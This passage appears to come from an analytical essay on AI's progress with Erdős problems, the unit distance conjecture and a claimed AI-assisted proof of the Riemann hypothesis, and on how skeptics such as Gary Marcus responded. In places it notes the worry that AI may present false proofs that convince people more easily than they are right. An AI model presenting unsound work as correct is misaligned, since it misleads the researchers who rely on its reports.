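Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Bubeck deleted his post the next day and said people had misunderstood him. The Decoder reported that most of the original posts soon disappeared and that the researchers admitted their mistake.

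Marcus wrote in *Erdosgate* that, "oversimplifying slightly", GPT-5 had crawled the web for solutions to problems that were already solved. He did not believe Bubeck's explanation, and compared the episode to OpenAI's 2019 claim that a robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube, which he had also found misleading. He criticized people for accepting the news so quickly, and suspected they believed it because they wanted to.

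Bubeck later gave a longer defense, and Marcus added part of it to his post. Bubeck said he had been excited about how such tools help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand" existing knowledge, not about AI making discoveries on its own. His October 11 post supports this, since he stated plainly there what the model had done. It also means that he knew the difference when he wrote the ambiguous post on Friday. Weil's statement was false on any reading, because a problem with a published solution is not unsolved. Bloom's correction was enough to prove Marcus right about the announcement.

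### What GPT-5 had actually done

Some critics also drew conclusions about the model. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, published in Bloomberg, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had told it to search the internet for existing solutions, and it gave them references that they could check. They describe the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which OpenAI published that November. The false claim of originality came from OpenAI's staff. Because the task was to find proofs, the results provide almost no evidence of whether GPT-5 could construct them.

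The searches were also harder than "crawled the web" suggests. The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question and proves a more general result in different terms. The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work behind that remark was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

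On problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper about bipartite graphs, which are networks whose points split into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős had asked about large sets of points with no links between them. The larger of the two groups is such a set and contains at least half of the points, so the paper's result gave a partial answer. GPT-5 supplied this step itself, which is easy but beyond an ordinary search engine.

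Tao thought that the most immediate value of AI in mathematics was in speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches, not in solving the hardest open problems. He and Bloom also began posting failed searches on the site. If several models can't find a solution to a problem, one is less likely to exist in print, which makes any later claim of a new proof easier to judge.

The November paper contains better evidence for the retrieval argument than the Erdős list. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it gave them an elegant proof of half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. The two specialists thought the proof was new until they learned that Noga Alon of Princeton University had posted the full answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5's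 proof was the same as Alon's, but the model had not mentioned him.

The paper also has one example that counts against the skeptics. GPT-5 came up with a new idea for problem 848, and Sawhney and Sellke combined it with suggestions from three people on Bloom's site to solve the problem.

### The Erdős problems since then

In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site moved from "open" to "solved". Scientific American, relying on a page that Tao had started, reported that AI tools helped to move about 100 more between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of this help was in searching the literature. In many other cases, models combined known theorems, often in conversation with mathematicians. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

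A more systematic attempt that winter had similar results. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and human experts checked the most promising answers. The team resolved 13 problems, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five had solutions that seemed new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and warned of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI. They had already removed one solution from the new group after finding earlier work. By August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) put the split at nine old solutions and four new.

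Amateurs also used AI to solve problems that already had solutions. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced what they thought was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, turned out to have appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team.

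Barreto and Price had more success on January 4, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728. Nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao wrote that the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", though people had proved similar results by similar methods.

By the middle of the year the mix had changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries on Tao's page as of June 30:

| How AI contributed | Problems |
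|---|---|
| AI with no significant human help, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI with no significant human help, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI with no significant human help, building on known work | 37 |
| Significant work by both people and AI | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |

The categories overlap, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unchecked results as well as full solutions, so the table does not show how many problems AI solved. But the first two rows give a rough idea of how common rediscovery was. Of about 80 results that did not knowingly build on earlier work, about 30 percent turned out to be closely related to published results. Earlier work may still be found for some of the other 57, but retrieval from the literature no longer looks like the usual explanation for AI's results.

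Tao's page does not list how many problems people tried without success, a number Marcus often asks for. A second DeepMind team published that number for its own attempts. In May, Quanta Magazine reports, the team's best system autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open problems, about 2.5 percent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. That cost was low enough to make the attempts worthwhile even though most failed. The team tried only problems that people had already written in formal logic, so the rate may not hold for the rest of Bloom's list.

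The solutions were also becoming more original. Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that some of Price and Barreto's first solutions had mostly rehashed known techniques. In April, Price got ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists who had tried the problem had begun by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT left it in its original form and found an approach that surprised them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, a frequent critic of hype about AI mathematics, called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier Erdős solutions. He remained fairly unimpressed by what AI had achieved up to then, but thought the skeptics were wrong about its potential.

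## How have the skeptics responded to the research results of 2026?

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid does better. Because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4², a point well inside a grid of whole numbers has twelve neighbours at distance 5, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances 1. Erdős chose distances that occur in as many ways as possible, so the number of pairs grew slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough.

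OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its unreleased models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014. That is small, but any fixed positive δ contradicts the conjecture.

Mathematicians can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and factor them into primes. Erdős got more equal distances by using more and more primes within this number system. The model instead fixed the primes and moved to ever larger number systems, as Arul Shankar explained in a companion paper by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, 2026).

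Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" the next day, but complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it had trained the model, what the proof had cost or how many prompts had failed. OpenAI's announcement had partly addressed the last point with a chart of how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing power. But the company had found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it did not say how many attempts had failed. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, similarly worried that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She wrote that it will often be easier for AI to convince people than to be right.

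People also disagreed about whether the model had produced the result autonomously. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch reported in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) that Marcus considered the result AI-assisted. Cal Newport, in the email that Marcus published, wrote that mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewritten it as a proof. According to Alon and colleagues, however, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that there had been "no human intervention" once the model had the problem.

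The prompt also matters, because telling the model to look for a counterexample would have been a large hint. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself and never considered disproving the conjecture. According to a commenter on Gasarch's post, the published prompt asked the model to prove or disprove the conjecture. Gasarch sided with the mathematicians, and the evidence favours them, though it is incomplete because OpenAI released only an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

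### Recombination and patience

The model could not have retrieved a finished proof, because nobody had disproved the conjecture before. Recalling the literature would have misled the model, because specialists had assumed the conjecture was true in most of what they wrote about it.

The weaker claim that the model recombined known techniques is still defensible. The companion paper traces the main ideas to earlier work, and mathematicians had already used the same infinite sequences of number systems to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Schneier and a co-author argued in August that AI's advances were either counterexamples or new uses of known methods, and that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

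The credit recombination deserves depends on how hard the combination was to find. Wood believed that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. But one of them, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly tried. He had considered letting the number systems grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it is hard to keep track of so many changing quantities. Sawin also pointed out that replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives exactly the same bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would help.

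Newport did not think the result made the model "smarter" than mathematicians. He compared it to the software that let architects such as Frank Gehry design more daring buildings, and quoted Bloom's remark that the AI combined "superhuman levels of patience" with wide technical knowledge. Patience clearly mattered, but there are far too many possible constructions to try blindly, so the model also needed some way of telling which ones were promising. Shankar, who studied its reasoning, saw it run quickly through a wide range of ideas and then work methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

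Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guessed that this proof would need fairly few, and that the 2010 solution to Erdős's related distinct distances problem would have needed many more. This fits Newport's view that the problem suited AI. But Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked.

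### OpenAI's 372 results

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians already knew that the important zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none lie to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8.

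Marcus responded the next day in a post he wrote hastily before a flight. OpenAI had described its method as the "same procedure" with an unreleased model, and he wrote that this "would never pass peer review". He wanted to know whether the model had written each proof in one go and then checked it in Lean, or had alternated between writing and checking. He also wrote that "we know nothing about the failure rate" or the training.

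He was wrong about the failure rate, or at least soon out of date. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 results OpenAI claimed were therefore about 9 percent of the total. OpenAI described 63 percent of those results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of all the problems. The average result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000. By the time they reported these figures, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

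About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, so readers can trust those proofs without knowing the procedure behind them. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with such a certificate had needed retracting by late November, while several without one had. But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the release.

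Marcus's other complaints were sound. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average does not indicate how long it took. The overall success rate also does not show whether the model reported failure or presented false proofs in the other 3,600 or so cases.

The release also weakened the argument that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, since only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, the kind of result that Gowers had said in May would have disturbed him more.

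### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a number theorist and Harvard junior fellow who now works at Anthropic. The proof puts a much smaller limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number than the October result did. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion. For that count, October's limit on the error is roughly 30 billion and the new one is roughly a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

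The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all of it and checked it with a second, independently written program. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that every check had passed by the next day and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

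Marcus said that "current AI could *not* have done it on its own", because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. He also said that the work depended heavily on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years.

Alpöge's own account supports the first point only for the earlier part of the work. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had secretly planned to work on the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He set himself and Claude the task of combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogous situation. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One of its suggestions, about how many times to repeat a step in the construction, was so surprising that he expected it to make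 mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his timeline as running from one of OpenAI's October 6 results to November 16.

In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it found a lesser result about the zeros instead. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, while the people involved did little more than tell it to "keep going". The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to extend its approaches to the full hypothesis. A rough comparison with this attempt suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered, but he may also have had a stronger model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote that he did not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing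 power.

The proof was therefore AI-assisted, and Marcus was right to correct people who thought Claude had done it alone. Neither the August failure nor Alpöge's account shows whether AI *could* have done it alone.

Lean's main job is to check proofs, so Marcus's description of it as a "solving system" needs qualification. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized" their arguments, which suggests that Lean was more important for confirming the proof than for finding its central ideas. The May disproof is a clearer case because mathematicians first checked it by reading it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later described a version in 14,831 lines of Lean, which took two earlier theorems as given.

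Marcus cited the proof's supposed length of 250,000 pages as a sign that it was hardly elegant, but Alpöge admitted the next day that the figure was a joke (Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »*, 2026). Rubinstein's page lists a shortened version of the proof from November 25. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. Alpöge had called some of its ideas new in his announcement, but described the argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Too few people understand the proof yet to say how much of it recombines existing ideas.

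Marcus had also underestimated how soon this might happen. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Marcus called an OpenAI employee "misleading" for suggesting that AI might solve the hypothesis. Others also expected it to take years. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050.

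### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Marcus doubts that this success will carry over to fields like medicine and business, where no program can check most of the work. That was the point of his comparison with Deep Blue, whose victory he called an "absolutely amazing use of brute force".

Even in mathematics, automatic checking used to require a lot of human labour, because someone had to translate each proof from ordinary language into a formal language that software can check. Automating this translation for arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature is one of ten tasks in a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000.

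AI has come close to doing this. In August 2026 Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, with no unproved steps, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Kevin Buzzard had begun a project to formalize it in 2024 and expected the work to take years. Marcus can still argue that AI has not met the condition, because a few famous successes do not show that it can handle "arbitrary" proofs. The other nine tasks include writing reliable legal briefs and Pulitzer-calibre books, so the bet as a whole is closer to a test of generality.

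Cryptography is one field where mathematical ability has had practical consequences. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Claude, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. Deep Blue did nothing comparable outside chess. But breaking codes is largely mathematics, and people can test whether an attack works, so these results are consistent with Marcus's view that AI does best where checking is easy.

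Some people accept that view and find it alarming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods should extend to anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, AI could succeed at many more kinds of tasks without succeeding at the ones Marcus has in mind.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of those tasks. It gives AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video animation, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Fable 5.2 still failed on most projects, but AI has clearly improved at work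 that can't be graded automatically.

That does not show that training in mathematics caused the improvement. Companies also trained their models on programming and office work and gave them more computing power, and any of these could have helped. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether they had the mathematical training. The models' abilities are also uneven. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved most of First Proof's third batch, completed only about 21 percent of the freelance projects.

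Newport also argued that a generally brilliant model would be solving problems worth more money than pure mathematics, and Marcus noted that the Riemann proof had barely moved Anthropic's share price. The share price is weak evidence about how general the model's abilities are, because investors may have seen no revenue in the theorem or may have already expected such progress.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

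*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, objects on other grounds, arguing that a proof should be intelligible, that mathematicians should be able to share it, and that it should give them insight. A mathematician can in principle go through an ordinary proof and see why the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it, but nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code.

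The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thought people like Conrad still had in mind a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it.

Aaronson also values understanding highly, but he does not think a proof has to wait for it. He expects mathematicians to need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof, and thinks they will not be satisfied until they have. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he rejected the idea that companies should leave open problems alone. He argued that the problems are there for anyone to solve. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career working toward one of the conjectures that OpenAI's model proved in October.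 She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, but thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

De Toffoli and Duede's objection is about what mathematics is for, so it does not count against the systems' ability. It also applies much better to some results than to others. The nine mathematicians produced a short, readable version of the unit distance disproof in time for its announcement, and Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when he asked himself whether it had taught them something new. Quanta Magazine reported that he and three colleagues later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Mathematicians are at a much earlier stage in understanding the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, is already 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.
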